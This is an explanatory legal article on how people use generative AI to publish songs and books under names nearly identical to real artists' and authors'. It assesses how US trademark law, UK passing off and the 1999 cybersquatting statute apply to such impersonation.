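# Legal protection against AI impersonation under near-identical names

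## How impersonation under near-identical names works

Impersonation under a near-identical name means publishing songs, books or websites under a name that differs slightly from a real one and that people are likely to mistake for it. The altered name is a near-miss name. The person, band, author or company behind the real name is the name holder, and whoever publishes the imitation, often anonymously, is the uploader. Counterfeiters and owners of misspelled web addresses have worked this way for decades. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, music or pictures on request, lets a single uploader quickly publish a whole catalog under such a name. Name holders in the United States can turn to trademark law, a 1999 statute on abusive web addresses, and state-law rights in a person's name and image. These laws are mostly older than generative AI.

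In one of the better documented cases, an act called King Lizard Wizard appeared on Spotify some months after the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard left the service. The band had removed its music in July 2025 to protest chief executive Daniel Ek's investment in a military AI company. Tangermann reports in *King Gizzard Pulled Their Music From Spotify in Protest* that each of the impostor's songs had the title and lyrics of a real King Gizzard song, and that some tracks listed the band's frontman, Stu Mackenzie, as composer. A search for "King Gizzard" showed the impostor directly below the band's abandoned profile, and the top song result was the impostor's version of "Rattlesnake".

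That one track drew more than 32,000 plays, according to The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for Spotify to supplant King Gizzard*, and Moderelli (2025), in *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard Respond to AI Clone on Spotify*, reports that the act had more than 35,000 listeners. Some of them got the track through Release Radar, a playlist of new music that Spotify compiles automatically for each listener. One of these listeners complained on Reddit, other fans joined in, and by December 9 the tracks were gone. Moderelli dates the act's arrival to early December, but Tangermann's *King Gizzard Responds to Being Impersonated by AI on Spotify* dates it to November, which fits better with the weeks it spent online. Tangermann reports that Mackenzie responded to the impersonation by saying "we are truly doomed". Spotify said that it prohibits artist impersonation and had paid no royalties on the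 streams, according to Engadget's *An AI copycat of King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard went unnoticed* (2025).

The case is an easier test of the law on names than it looks, because the band had a complaint that did not depend on the name. Copying lyrics word for word infringes the copyright in them, whatever name is on the track and whether or not the melodies are copied too. Reporters disagree about the melodies. Complete Music Update describes them as new and AI-generated, while Moderelli says the uploader often copied them.

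Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, faced the reverse case, in which fake books used her exact name with no known copying. In August 2023 Friedman (2023) found at least five titles on Amazon that credited her as author, among them *How to Write and Publish an eBook Quickly and Make Money*. She had written none of them and believed they were AI output because they read like ChatGPT's answers when she asked it to imitate her. When she complained, Amazon asked for "any trademark registration numbers that relate to your claim". She had none, so Amazon closed the case and left the books on sale. They disappeared within a day of her blog post about them, which she attributed largely to her standing in the industry. Copyright did not help her, because writing a completely new work under someone else's name does not infringe it, as the lawyer David Boag points out in Bloomberg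 Law's *Fake Books on Amazon Drive Authors to Shield Their Names From AI* (2023).

Being well known in one's field does not always get a platform to act. In August 2025 the cardiologist Eric Topol warned of dozens of cookbooks and health guides on Amazon under his name and image. According to The Decoder's *Amazon is still struggling to stem the flood of AI-generated fake books* (2025), he had reported them repeatedly and received only generic links in reply, and at least one buyer had bought a copy because of his name. Topol and Friedman could at least say that the name was theirs and that they had not written the books. Someone whose name an uploader has altered must first persuade others that the altered name refers to them.

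Other uploaders put the real name in the title and a throwaway name in the byline. The day after the journalist Kara Swisher published her memoir in February 2024, Gizmodo's *AI Grifters Fill Amazon With Kara Swisher Memoir Ripoffs* counted 21 books about her that were almost certainly AI-written, by authors such as "Fred W. Smith" and "Jane Coelho". 404 Media found that Coelho had also produced biographies of the British politician Rory Stewart and the actor Tom Selleck that year. Dzsubák (2026), in *Hatalmas botrány az Amazonon, nem tudott róla, mégis könyvet írtak az életéről*, reports a fake AI biography of the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill and a bestselling one of the murdered activist Charlie Kirk, and Kendzior (2026) found a "biography" that was a near-verbatim copy of Kendzior's own book. The law on names fits these books poorly, because honest biographers also put their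 subject's name in the title and nothing in the name is false. Any mistake readers make is in thinking that the subject took part or that the book is the memoir they were looking for.

### From target to payout

An uploader starts with a name that people already search for. King Gizzard was an unusually good choice because fans who looked for the band on Spotify found an abandoned profile. Fake books often follow a real book's release. In March 2024 the Authors Guild, a professional association of American writers, reported that nearly every prominent new book seemed to attract one or more sham companions within a couple of days of going on sale. Sports events likewise prompt instant biographies. Little-known artists are also impersonated. Lyman-Schmidt (2026), in *AI Bots Stole My Music*, writes as half of Makeshift Hammer, a Philadelphia folk duo whose members have always needed other jobs.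 Hansen and Sandnes (2026), in *Eirunn fra Tromsø fant KI-versjon av seg selv på Spotify*, report that a singer from Tromsø, Norway, made no progress when she tried to remove a fake profile of herself from Spotify. Small acts have fewer fans watching for fakes, which may be part of their appeal to impersonators.

Next comes the name, and there are several ways to alter one.

- Dropping words: take "Gizzard & the" out of King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, and King Lizard Wizard is what remains.
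- Adding something: the fake medical journal in Retraction Watch's *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others* had a web address that joined "e-" to PubMed, the name of the US government's index of medical research.
- Recombining real names: books on jazz came out under the names "Frank Gioia" and "Ted Alkyer", a shuffle of the critic Ted Gioia and the magazine editor Frank Alkyer.
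- Getting details wrong: the same fake journal listed Topol as an author beside colleagues whose initials were slightly off.
- Misspelling: "Jane Freidman", to invent an example, would pass on a thumbnail-sized cover. The Authors Guild's own notice about the jazz books gives the two real men's surnames as "Goia" and "Alyer".
- Swapping similar characters: "Friedrnan" has an "r" and an "n" where the "m" should be, and a zero can stand in for the letter O.

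The same methods work on titles. Lyman-Schmidt's duo found its recordings on an album credited to an unrelated artist name, "Carey Dupont", with "All My Friends" changed to "All My Friend" and "Banker and a Liar" changed to "Bankers and Liars". The motive is unclear, but the uploader may have wanted to stop an automatic check from matching the copies to the originals.

Making the content takes little more than a prompt. Tangermann suspects that the King Lizard Wizard uploader fed the band's lyrics into a music generator and told it to copy the band's sound. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes online communities where novelists can find detailed instructions for turning a one-line premise into a finished book. An uploader can also skip generation and reuse an artist's recordings. The "Carey Dupont" tracks were Makeshift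 Hammer's actual recordings, slightly slowed down or sped up.

Then the uploader has to get the work onto a platform, a service such as Spotify or Amazon that hosts, sells or recommends what others upload. For music, this usually means going through a distributor, a company such as DistroKid that delivers a customer's tracks to many streaming services. Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d'artistes* (2026) describes how an uploader generates a song with Suno or Udio, adds an AI-made cover, and ticks the boxes on a distributor's upload form that identify the track as a real band's. In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (2026) tried this with a song made in Udio from a simple prompt. The song appeared on the verified Spotify page of the Brooklyn punk band Lathe of Heaven, and on its Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music pages, without the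 band's knowledge.

Although taking over a band's exact name is easy, impersonators probably use near-identical names to keep their tracks off the band's own page, where the band and its followers would see them. Maiberg thought any fan would have spotted the fake at once. An act with a near-identical name gets a separate page that the band does not control and that a check for exact matches will not find. Books involve fewer steps, because Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, takes files straight from the uploader, with no gatekeeper and almost no listing cost.

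Finding customers used to be the hard part for a counterfeiter, but the platform's software now does much of that work. Release Radar recommended King Lizard Wizard to people who had never searched for it, and when a 404 Media reporter searched Amazon for Swisher's memoir, Coelho's *Silicon Valley's Bulldog* was the next result. The book-market study's lead author, Tuhin Chakrabarty, told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, that so many AI-generated titles now appear under the search terms tied to a lesser-known author's book that the book itself may drop out of the related listings.

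When someone plays a song like Maiberg's, the royalties go to the uploader and the band gets nothing, unless the platform withholds the money, as Spotify says it did with King Lizard Wizard. Most sham books probably earn very little. Friedman's had no customer reviews, and most of them sank to the bottom of the search results. Publishing many titles makes up for that. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a romance author, "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is roughly 250 copies a title, which is a good return when a book takes an afternoon of prompting rather than months of writing. Hart's case does not involve impersonation, but the same arithmetic applies to impersonators.

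### What generation changes

According to the Authors Guild, scammers used to have to pay human writers, often abroad, but can now produce the text at virtually no cost. The number of variants is therefore limited mainly by what platforms allow. Rogelberg reports that Amazon caps new titles at three a day, which still permits more than a thousand a year from one account. *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, by the journalist Andrew Lawler in The American Scholar, puts the cap lower, at ten a week, and describes a "historian" with no biography or online presence who exceeded it by publishing 13 books in one week of autumn 2025.

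Replacing a removed book is faster too. Lawler asks what would stop the people behind "Whiting" from adjusting the title, changing the pseudonym, rewording the text and publishing again. Little seems to prevent this. Amazon keeps the uploader's identity confidential, so an injured author does not know whom to sue and is left complaining about one listing at a time.

The quality of impersonations has also changed, which matters for any claim that depends on whether buyers are mistaken. In 2023 Friedman could recognize machine prose from the first pages. The archaeologist Eric Cline told Lawler that a "Whiting" book on his own subject, the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations, "reads beautifully and is accurate", and readers left admiring reviews of others in the series. Music seems more uneven. The impersonation of Lathe of Heaven that Maiberg described was off-key, and Moderelli found the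 King Lizard Wizard tracks crude, though they still drew tens of thousands of listeners.

It is hard to say how much of the flood of books and songs is impersonation, because the following figures don't separate works under borrowed names from the rest. Monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, according to a count cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews. Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in 20% of the 14,419 self-published novels they tested. Holt (2026) reports in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that Spotify has taken 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of its recommendations without necessarily deleting them.

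### Trademarks, personal names and the four parties

A trademark is a word, name, symbol or other sign that tells buyers who stands behind a product. Its owner can stop others from using a similar sign where ordinary buyers would probably be mistaken about who made, sponsored or approved the goods, which lawyers call likelihood of confusion. In the United States, the right comes from using the mark in trade. Registration is optional but brings advantages, such as a claim that extends to parts of the country where the owner does not yet sell, according to a review in the law journal Jotwell. The federal Lanham Act protects registered marks and, in section 43(a), unregistered ones.

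Most personal names do not count as marks at first, since many people may share a name and each has an honest reason to use it. A personal name becomes a mark when it acquires secondary meaning, which happens when the public comes to link it with one source. "Jane Friedman" on a guide to publishing has secondary meaning if readers of such guides take it to mean this Jane Friedman rather than anyone with that name. The usual evidence is long use, sales, advertising and press coverage. Courts protect an invented band name such as King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard without proof of secondary meaning, because nobody else needs the words to describe themselves or their music.

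Few authors register their names as trademarks. Boag called Friedman's plan to do so "a bit unusual", and noted that a single book title cannot be a trademark in the US, though a series title can. Amazon asked Friedman for a registration number, which the Lanham Act does not require.

Four parties can be involved in one fake track, and they know different things. The uploader picks the name and the content, and is usually the only one who intends to deceive. The distributor holds the uploader's account and payment details and handles the track before its release, but has no audience. The platform has the audience, ranks and recommends the track, and can take it down. The maker of the AI tool, such as Udio, supplies the sound or the text and may never learn what name ends up on it, unless the user types the name into the prompt. For self-published books, Amazon is both distributor and platform.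 For a website, the registrar that sells the address and the company that hosts the pages fill the distributor's role.

### Four test cases

Real incidents tend to combine several wrongs. King Lizard Wizard, for example, used copied lyrics as well as a near-identical name. The four cases below separate the question of the name from copyright.

- (A) An anonymous uploader releases AI-generated songs on a streaming service under a band's name with some of its words missing. The songs imitate the band's style, but the lyrics and melodies are new. The service recommends them to the band's fans.
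- (B) A self-published book, newly generated, appears on Amazon under an author's altered name and on that author's usual subject, like the jazz books by "Frank Gioia". The author is well known in one field and has never registered the name as a trademark.
- (C) Someone registers a web address that misspells a company's registered trademark by one letter and fills it with a generated site in the company's style. The fake medical journal came close to this: its homepage resembled the publisher Springer Nature's, and it went offline within hours of Topol's public complaint.
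- (D) The near match is innocent. One version is an honest namesake, a second writer whose name really is Jane Friedman, a possibility that Quartz raised about the 2023 books and that Friedman conceded when she noted that other legitimate authors share her name. The other is a parodist, say a comedy act whose twist on a famous band's name is the joke and whose page makes that plain. Either may have used AI to make the work. Software that compares only names would flag them both along with A and B.

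## The view that trademark law already covers it

Many trademark disputes are about names that almost match. In 1961 a federal appeals court considered whether Polarad was too close to Polaroid, and in 1979 another compared Sleekcraft boats with Slickcraft boats. Debevoise's *Key Trademark Developments in 2025* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that a California court ruled for OpenAI against a competitor called "Open AI", with a space. The competitor has appealed. People who think the Lanham Act already covers near-miss names see King Lizard Wizard as another such case. All of these cases depend on likelihood of confusion, and it makes no difference whether the defendant copied a song or a book, or whether a generator produced the music, because the listener makes the same mistake.

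The Authors Guild says sham books exploit the goodwill in authors' names, deceive customers and draw sales away from real books, which is close to a textbook description of trademark infringement. But the Guild does not conclude that existing law is enough, and it lobbies for a federal right of publicity that would cover an author's name and recognizable style.

### What sections 32 and 43(a) require

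Section 32 of the Lanham Act (15 U.S.C. § 1114) protects registered marks. The owner must show that the defendant, without consent, used a "reproduction, counterfeit, copy, or colorable imitation" of the mark in commerce, in connection with selling, distributing or advertising goods or services, and in a way likely to cause confusion. The Act defines "colorable imitation" to include any mark that resembles a registered one closely enough to make confusion likely. The statute's wording therefore covers a near-identical name, whether the uploader dropped a word or replaced an "m" with "rn".

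Section 43(a) does not require registration. It covers any word, name, symbol or false designation of origin that is likely to confuse people about where goods come from, or about whether another person is affiliated with the goods or has sponsored or approved them. Anyone who believes the use is likely to damage them can sue. The owner of an unregistered name must first prove that the name works as a mark, which registration makes much easier.

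Neither section requires proof that the defendant knew of the mark or meant to deceive. It also matters little whether the name belongs to a product or an organization. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, used the same confusion test for business names in a 1989 opinion available on Justia, and that rule readily covers band names.

### The confusion factors and test case A

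Judges decide whether confusion is likely by working through a list of factors, and each appeals court has its own list. The Ninth Circuit's list, from *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats* (1979), has eight: the strength of the mark, the proximity of the goods, the similarity of the marks, actual confusion, marketing channels, buyer care, the defendant's intent, and the chance that either side will expand into the other's market. The Second Circuit's list, from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961), is nearly the same but replaces marketing channels with the quality of the defendant's product.

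*Sleekcraft* is a useful comparison for case A, the band name with some words missing. AMF sold family boats as Slickcraft. A builder named Nescher, who had not heard of that name, began selling racing boats as Sleekcraft. The trial judge thought confusion unlikely, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed and found infringement.

Both lists were meant for goods that do not compete directly. Anderson wrote that when goods do compete, courts will usually find infringement if the marks are similar enough. In case A, the uploader and the band both offer recorded songs to the same listeners, so the band starts from a better position than AMF did.

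Similarity comes first in practice, since a court that finds two names dissimilar will rarely find confusion. Judges compare the sight, sound and meaning of names as buyers encounter them in the market, and give similarities more weight than differences. Slick and Sleek are near synonyms that differ by two letters, and the ending "craft" added to the resemblance even though no boat maker can own that word. King Lizard Wizard keeps three of the band's words in their original order, along with some of the sound and the image of a reptile wizard. An uploader could reasonably argue that the missing word, "Gizzard", is the one people remember, but judges compare whole names, and a listener skimming search results may not notice which word is missing.

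Streaming services make similar names harder to tell apart. Nescher's logo distinguished his boats from AMF's wherever it appeared, but it was often missing, which helped AMF's case. A streaming service shows every act's name in the same typeface, so listeners can tell two acts apart only by the cover art and profile picture, which the uploader also chooses.

A trademark owner does not always win against a rival with a nearly identical name. Debevoise, which represented the defendant, describes a Texas trial in which the maker of Clase Azul tequila failed to stop a rival called Casa Azul. Both words were common in the tequila trade, and buyers knew Clase Azul mainly by its hand-painted bottle. That defense is harder to make against a band with an invented name like King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, because few other acts have a reason to use those words.

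In case A, relatedness and expansion need little discussion because the goods are the same. Marketing channels also favor the band, because the fake appears in the same search results and playlists. King Gizzard did not abandon its mark by leaving Spotify, though the uploader might argue that the band no longer traded there, because it went on selling records elsewhere. An owner abandons a mark only by ceasing to use it with no intention of resuming, and three consecutive years without use count as initial evidence of abandonment.

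The evidence on buyer care is more mixed. AMF won even though boat buyers studied their expensive purchases beforehand. A streaming subscriber pays nothing extra for a track and may never have chosen it, since a playlist can start it automatically, which suggests very little care. But fans know a band's catalog well, and fans exposed King Lizard Wizard. Anderson's opinion accepts that buyers' expertise raises the standard of care, but it also counts credulous buyers as part of the public. Both kinds of listener use streaming services, and the platform records a play before an expert has had time to react.

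The intent factor strongly favors the band. Nescher chose his name in good faith and added a logo when AMF complained. Had he known of AMF's Slickcraft mark and deliberately copied it, the court would have presumed that he could deceive the public. The uploader in case A almost certainly knows the band, since the songs imitate its style. King Lizard Wizard's uploader even credited the real band's frontman as composer. The band may struggle to question an anonymous defendant about motive, but a judge can infer it from the choice of name and sound together.

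A trademark's strength depends on how distinctive the name is and how many people recognize it. An invented name gets wide protection, while a descriptive one gets little. Anderson called Slickcraft a weak mark but still found infringement, because the two names were nearly identical and the boats were closely related. Names made of ordinary words do worse. In 2025 the Federal Circuit threw out a jury verdict for the maker of The Comfy, a wearable blanket, partly because "comfy" merely describes blankets. King Gizzard has a strong mark. A band with a plain name such as the Neighbors would have to rely on its fame, and a little-known duo like Makeshift Hammer has a distinctive name that few people recognize.

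Evidence of actual confusion helps but is not necessary. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.18 Infringement—Likelihood of Confusion—Factors—Sleekcraft Test*, which the court's committee revised in September 2025, tells jurors to weigh any mistakes against the opportunities for them. The track's tens of thousands of plays don't show how many listeners were mistaken. Some thought they were hearing the band, while others may have let the track run without wondering who made it. A few online complaints prove little. The Comfy's maker relied on some confused comments under an Amazon listing, and the Federal Circuit was not persuaded. Surveys and click data can supply the missing evidence, but they cost money.

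The quality of the defendant's product, a factor found only in the *Polaroid* list, helps the band whether the songs are good or bad. Crude songs damage its reputation. Good ones, as Anderson said of Nescher's well-made boats, may strengthen the assumption that the two sellers are connected, and the owner still has no control over what comes next. Better generators will probably make this harm less obvious to listeners without reducing it.

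Courts do not simply total the factors, and the Ninth Circuit has warned that the test is "not like counting beans". Still, nearly everything in case A suggests confusion, and the most doubtful point, the care that expert fans take, is unlikely to outweigh the rest. The band could probably stop the uploader from using the name, but it could not use these sections to stop the same person from releasing the same songs under an unrelated name, because a style of music is not a mark.

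### Personal names and false endorsement

In Case B, the generated book under an author's altered name, the author must also prove secondary meaning, because she has never registered the name and her claim falls under section 43(a). An author like Friedman has good evidence of it. Bloomberg Law reports that she has written about publishing for 25 years and blogged since 2008. The fake books are also evidence, since an uploader has little reason to borrow a name that readers do not recognize, and some courts, including the Ninth Circuit, treat deliberate copying as evidence of secondary meaning.

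The author would also have to address *Dastar*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the meaning of "origin" for creative works. An uploader could argue that a byline identifies who wrote the words, not who produced the goods.

A plaintiff can also claim false endorsement, arguing that the use of an identity wrongly suggests approval or participation. This claim relies on the words "sponsorship, or approval" in section 43(a). In 1985 Woody Allen obtained an injunction under that section against a video rental company that had used a look-alike in its advertisement. The Ninth Circuit accepted the same theory in 1992 for the singer Tom Waits, after a snack company hired an imitator of his voice. A near-identical name imitates a real name roughly as a look-alike imitates a face, and neither company avoided liability by using an imitator instead of the real person.

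The theory suits books and songs that seem to carry a known person's approval. The relevant public must recognize the plaintiff's identity, and the use must suggest that the plaintiff approves of something. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a New York court dismissed two voice actors' Lanham Act claims over clones of their voices. The theory also doesn't cover an accurate book about Kara Swisher by "Fred W. Smith" unless the cover or listing suggests that she took part.

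A dispute over an airport's name shows how broadly courts can interpret approval. Oakland renamed its airport San Francisco Bay Oakland International Airport, and San Francisco sued. The court found San Francisco's evidence that travelers would book the wrong airport fairly weak, but it issued a preliminary injunction in November 2024 because the name was likely to suggest an affiliation between the two. Oakland appealed. The same reasoning would cover an uploader using the name King Lizard Wizard if listeners realize it is not King Gizzard but take it for a side project.

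Case C, the misspelled web address, is easier to argue than case B because the company has registered its mark. The address is a colorable imitation of that mark, and section 32 covers it if the site offers or advertises anything. In domain name cases the Ninth Circuit gives most weight to the similarity of the names, the relatedness of the services, and whether both sides market on the web, and all three factors favor the company.

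On its face, then, the Lanham Act reaches cases A and C. It reaches case B if the author can prove secondary meaning.

### Registering a voice, a picture or a name

Some performers have tried to improve their position by registering more than their names. *New Celebrity Weapon*, an alert from the New York law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, describes filings by companies belonging to the actor Matthew McConaughey and to Taylor Swift. McConaughey's company had already registered a recording of him saying "alright alright alright", and on April 5, 2026 it applied to register a photograph of him. The phrase is registered for clothing, downloadable video and entertainment services, according to Cullen and Dykman's *Shake It Off, But Don’t Steal It* (2026). On April 24 Swift's company applied to register two recordings, "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift". It also applied to register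 a picture of her on stage with a pink guitar and silver boots (Fortune, 2026).

Other musicians have also applied. *A new era of protection* (Abramovitch, Chernyak and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lionel Richie filed four applications in June, including one for the spoken words "Easy like Sunday morning", and that the Backstreet Boys' company applied for "hi, we're the Backstreet Boys". Swift's applications were still pending in August. The trademark office has to decide whether the clips identify a source. Listeners may hear the opening words of a promotional recording as a greeting rather than a brand, and Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift’s ‘Bad Blood’ With AI Proves Sound Trademarks’ Rise* lists distinctiveness among the points the examiner must consider.

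If the registrations succeed, Swift could in theory act against anyone using a confusingly similar mark, according to Quarles' *Taylor Swift’s Trademark Filings for Her Voice and Image*. The filings address the imitation of voices and faces, so they would help against a fake advertisement that opens with her greeting in a cloned voice but do almost nothing against a near-identical name. The uploader in case A uses neither a spoken greeting nor a stage photograph, and a new song in Swift's style under the name "Tayler Swift" would copy neither of the clips.

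Ordinary name registrations do more here, as Swift's history illustrates. Her company has more than 175 active registrations and pending applications in the United States. In February 2026 it opposed a stylized logo for Swift Home, in which the word "Swift" looked too much like her signature, and the applicant gave the logo up, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The rule about similar marks has also worked against her. Gerben's *Taylor Swift’s Trademark for ‘Life of a Showgirl’ Refused by USPTO* reports that the trademark office refused her album title *The Life of a Showgirl* because someone else had registered "Confessions of a Showgirl". These examples concern registration, though, and overstate what a court would do about infringement, because the office resolves doubts against an applicant, who can always pick another name.

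If a writer like Friedman registered her name as a trademark, she could sue under section 32 with a presumption that the mark is valid. She would have the registration number that Amazon asked for and could join Amazon's Brand Registry, which the company says gives trademark owners "proactive protections" on its site. Registration can also make her eligible for the fixed damages that Congress set for counterfeits. But the trademark office registers an author's name only if the name identifies the source of a series of works, rather than just the writer of one of them.

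If Jane Friedman registered her name as a trademark, she would still have to prove that a variant such as "Jane Freidman" or "J. Friedmann" was close enough to be confusing. Under the U.S. Code, even the strongest form of registration is subject to proof of infringement.

### What a successful claim brings

An injunction is usually what a name holder wants most. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief* provision, a judge can order the defendant to stop, whether or not the mark is registered, and can require the defendant to report on compliance within thirty days. A judge can also act before trial, as in 2025, when a California court temporarily barred OpenAI and its partners from using the name IO after a company called IYO sued. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order although no IO product had gone on sale. Another court granted a request from the company that owns the name "Cameo" to stop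 OpenAI from using it for a feature of its video app.

The order need not ban a name outright. In *Sleekcraft*, the Ninth Circuit let Nescher keep his name as long as his logo appeared with it in every advertisement and on every sign. That compromise suited two honest firms that had each spent years building a business. It might also suit an honest namesake, who could add a middle initial or a line of biography, but it would be inappropriate in case A.

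The U.S. Code's *Recovery for violation of rights* also lets a winning plaintiff recover the defendant's profits, the plaintiff's own losses and the costs of the suit. To establish profits, the plaintiff need only prove the defendant's sales, and the defendant must prove any expenses to deduct. A judge can award up to three times the plaintiff's losses and, in exceptional cases, order the loser to pay legal fees. These remedies also apply to unregistered marks.

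The fixed awards for counterfeits are far larger, running from $1,000 to $200,000 per mark for each type of goods, or up to $2 million if the infringement was willful. A counterfeit is a mark identical to a registered one or "substantially indistinguishable" from it. King Lizard Wizard would not qualify as a counterfeit. "Jane Friedrnan" might, if the real name were registered for books, because a reader can hardly see the difference on a small screen. An uploader who changes the name more noticeably avoids these awards but remains liable for the other penalties.

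Without fixed damages, the profits from one fake may be too small to matter. Musicians commonly report earning three to five dollars per thousand streams, so the 32,000 plays of King Lizard Wizard's "Rattlesnake" would have earned about $100 to $160 if Spotify had paid for them. An uploader with hundreds of fake acts may earn much more, but each band can claim only for the acts that imitate it.

The profits may also belong to someone other than the defendant. In *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc.* (2025), two unrelated real estate companies fought over the name Dewberry. The infringer, Dewberry Group, reported losses, while the roughly thirty affiliated companies it served owned the buildings and collected the rent. The trial judge treated all the companies as one and ordered the Group to hand over nearly $43 million. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that award aside because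 the statute refers to the "defendant's profits" and the affiliates were not defendants.

The ruling left some ways around the problem. The Court did not decide whether a judge could award a similar amount under the statute's provision for a "just" sum, or whether courts could look beyond the Group's accounts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that judges need not accept clever bookkeeping, such as when a company charges its affiliates too little for infringing services. A plaintiff can also sue the affiliates, or prove that the separate companies are a sham.

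For near-identical names, *Dewberry* matters most when an uploader publishes through one company and collects royalties through another. The name holder then has to identify and sue both companies to recover the royalties. The name holder also cannot recover a distributor's fee or a platform's share of the revenue unless those businesses are defendants and are themselves liable.

### Passing off in the United Kingdom

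The United Kingdom has no general counterpart to section 43(a), but its courts have long allowed a claim called passing off, which also protects unregistered names. The House of Lords set out the usual test in 1990, in a dispute over lemon juice sold in lemon-shaped plastic bottles. The claimant must prove that customers associate the name or packaging with its goods (goodwill), that the defendant made a misrepresentation that leads or is likely to lead the public to believe the defendant's goods are the claimant's, and that the claimant has suffered or is likely to suffer damage.

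Case A meets all three if the band has customers in Britain. Dropping words from the name while copying the style misleads listeners about who made the songs, and the band loses streams and some control of its reputation. The band does not have to show that the uploader meant to deceive. A well-known author in case B could succeed on the same grounds. In 1998 the politician and diarist Alan Clark won a passing off claim against the *Evening Standard* over a spoof column called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". The paper had named the real writer, but too many readers would have missed that.

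Clark also won under section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which gives people a right not to be falsely named as the author of a work. That claim does not depend on goodwill, so it can help a new author who could not win a passing off claim. If the name used differs slightly from the author's, the author must still persuade the court that readers would think it referred to the author.

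### Where the view is weakest

Requiring public recognition leaves out many of the people uploaders impersonate. A new novelist with one book and few reviews cannot prove secondary meaning. The British law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) similarly worried that Amazon might do less for lesser-known authors than it did for Friedman. Defenders of trademark law can reply that an unknown name brings an uploader few sales, so nobody has reason to imitate most of the people left unprotected. That is partly right, but little-known musicians do find fakes of themselves, as the singer from Tromsø did. Uploaders who publish in bulk do not need any single name to sell well, and even a few bad books under a similar name could do a new writer lasting damage. Registration can help a beginner only if the trademark office accepts the name as a mark.

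The requirement of use in commerce is a smaller obstacle. A track on a paid service under a near-identical name, or a book for sale on Amazon, easily meets it. The requirement is harder to meet when an AI system shows a name to one user at a time. Cohere, an AI company that news publishers sued over invented articles bearing their names, argued that each answer was a one-off and that customers paid for access to the system, not for the answers. In November 2025 a New York judge let the claims go ahead, partly because Cohere showed the names to people on free trials and partly because the answers might draw readers away from the publishers. This early ruling decided only that the publishers had alleged enough to proceed, not that Cohere had infringed. It suggests that giving the fakes away would not by itself protect an uploader from a trademark claim.

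Location limits the claim more, because American courts can apply the Lanham Act only to use in the United States. Debevoise describes a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling about Nature's Day supplements, which a company made in California and sold only in Asia. The court considered only the domestic activity and found no likely confusion with Nature's Way, an established American brand. The statute covers an uploader abroad who sells to American listeners, although collecting a judgment may be difficult. Streams in other countries require claims under those countries' laws.

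The most serious objection is that relief comes one defendant at a time. A name holder who does not know the uploader's identity can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to demand records from the platform or distributor. That takes a lawyer and weeks or months, and the records may lead to a false name or to someone overseas. An injunction can forbid the uploader to use any confusingly similar name, so using another misspelling would be contempt of court, but it does not stop a different uploader with the same idea. Disputes can last for years even when the defendant is known. The Dewberry companies settled a suit in 2007 and were still in court in 2025.

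A name holder who waits to sue may be refused relief. Polaroid learned of Polarad in 1945 and did not sue until 1956, by which time the smaller company had grown from eight employees to more than 500. The Second Circuit refused relief because of the delay, without deciding whether the names were confusing. The court would probably be more forgiving of delay in case A, since the rule is strictest where the two sides sell different goods. Where a newcomer sells in the owner's own market, the court said, quoting an earlier opinion, "every sale is a separate wrong". Even so, a name holder has to find each fake and act on it promptly, and one person with a generator can publish several new ones in the time a lawyer takes to write one letter.

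## The view that the US cybersquatting statute is the better model

In the late 1990s, speculators were registering domain names (the part of a web address that someone has to register, such as spotify.com) that copied or misspelled well-known names. Lawyers call it cybersquatting when someone registers a domain name in bad faith to profit from another's trademark, and typosquatting when that name is a misspelling of the trademark. The Seattle Times' *Watch out* (2001) dates one of the first typosquatting cases to 1998, when someone registered Amazom.com and for a time showed visitors banner ads for Amazon's competitor Barnes & Noble. Congress responded in 1999 with the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act (ACPA). The bill's findings, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 106-140*, describe "unreasonable, intolerable, and overwhelming burdens on trademark owners".

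Someone who uploads AI-generated work under a near-identical name puts the name holder in much the same position as a cybersquatter does, which makes the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act (ACPA) attractive as a model. Congress wrote it with such names in mind. An ACPA suit depends on how similar the two names are and why the defendant chose the imitation, whereas an ordinary trademark suit depends on whether buyers would probably be confused. The ACPA also addresses two practical weaknesses of a trademark claim against an uploader: the profits from one fake are tiny, and the name holder often doesn't know whom to sue.

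### What the owner has to prove

The ACPA is section 43(d) of the Lanham Act (*False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden*, 15 U.S.C. § 1125(d)). A mark's owner must show that the mark was distinctive or famous when the defendant registered the domain name, that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the mark, and that the defendant had "a bad faith intent to profit from that mark". The owner of a famous mark can also act against domain names that dilute it, meaning they weaken the public's association of the mark with its owner, even if nobody confuses the two. The mark does not need to be registered. A personal name qualifies if it works as a mark, so an author like Friedman would again have to prove secondary meaning.

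The ACPA applies regardless of the parties' goods, so a domain name that misspells a boat maker's name can violate it even if the site shows only casino advertisements. The trademark owner does not have to wait for a sale or even a visitor, because registering the name with the required intent is enough. In *TMI, Inc. v. Maxwell* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found no separate requirement of commercial use in the ACPA.

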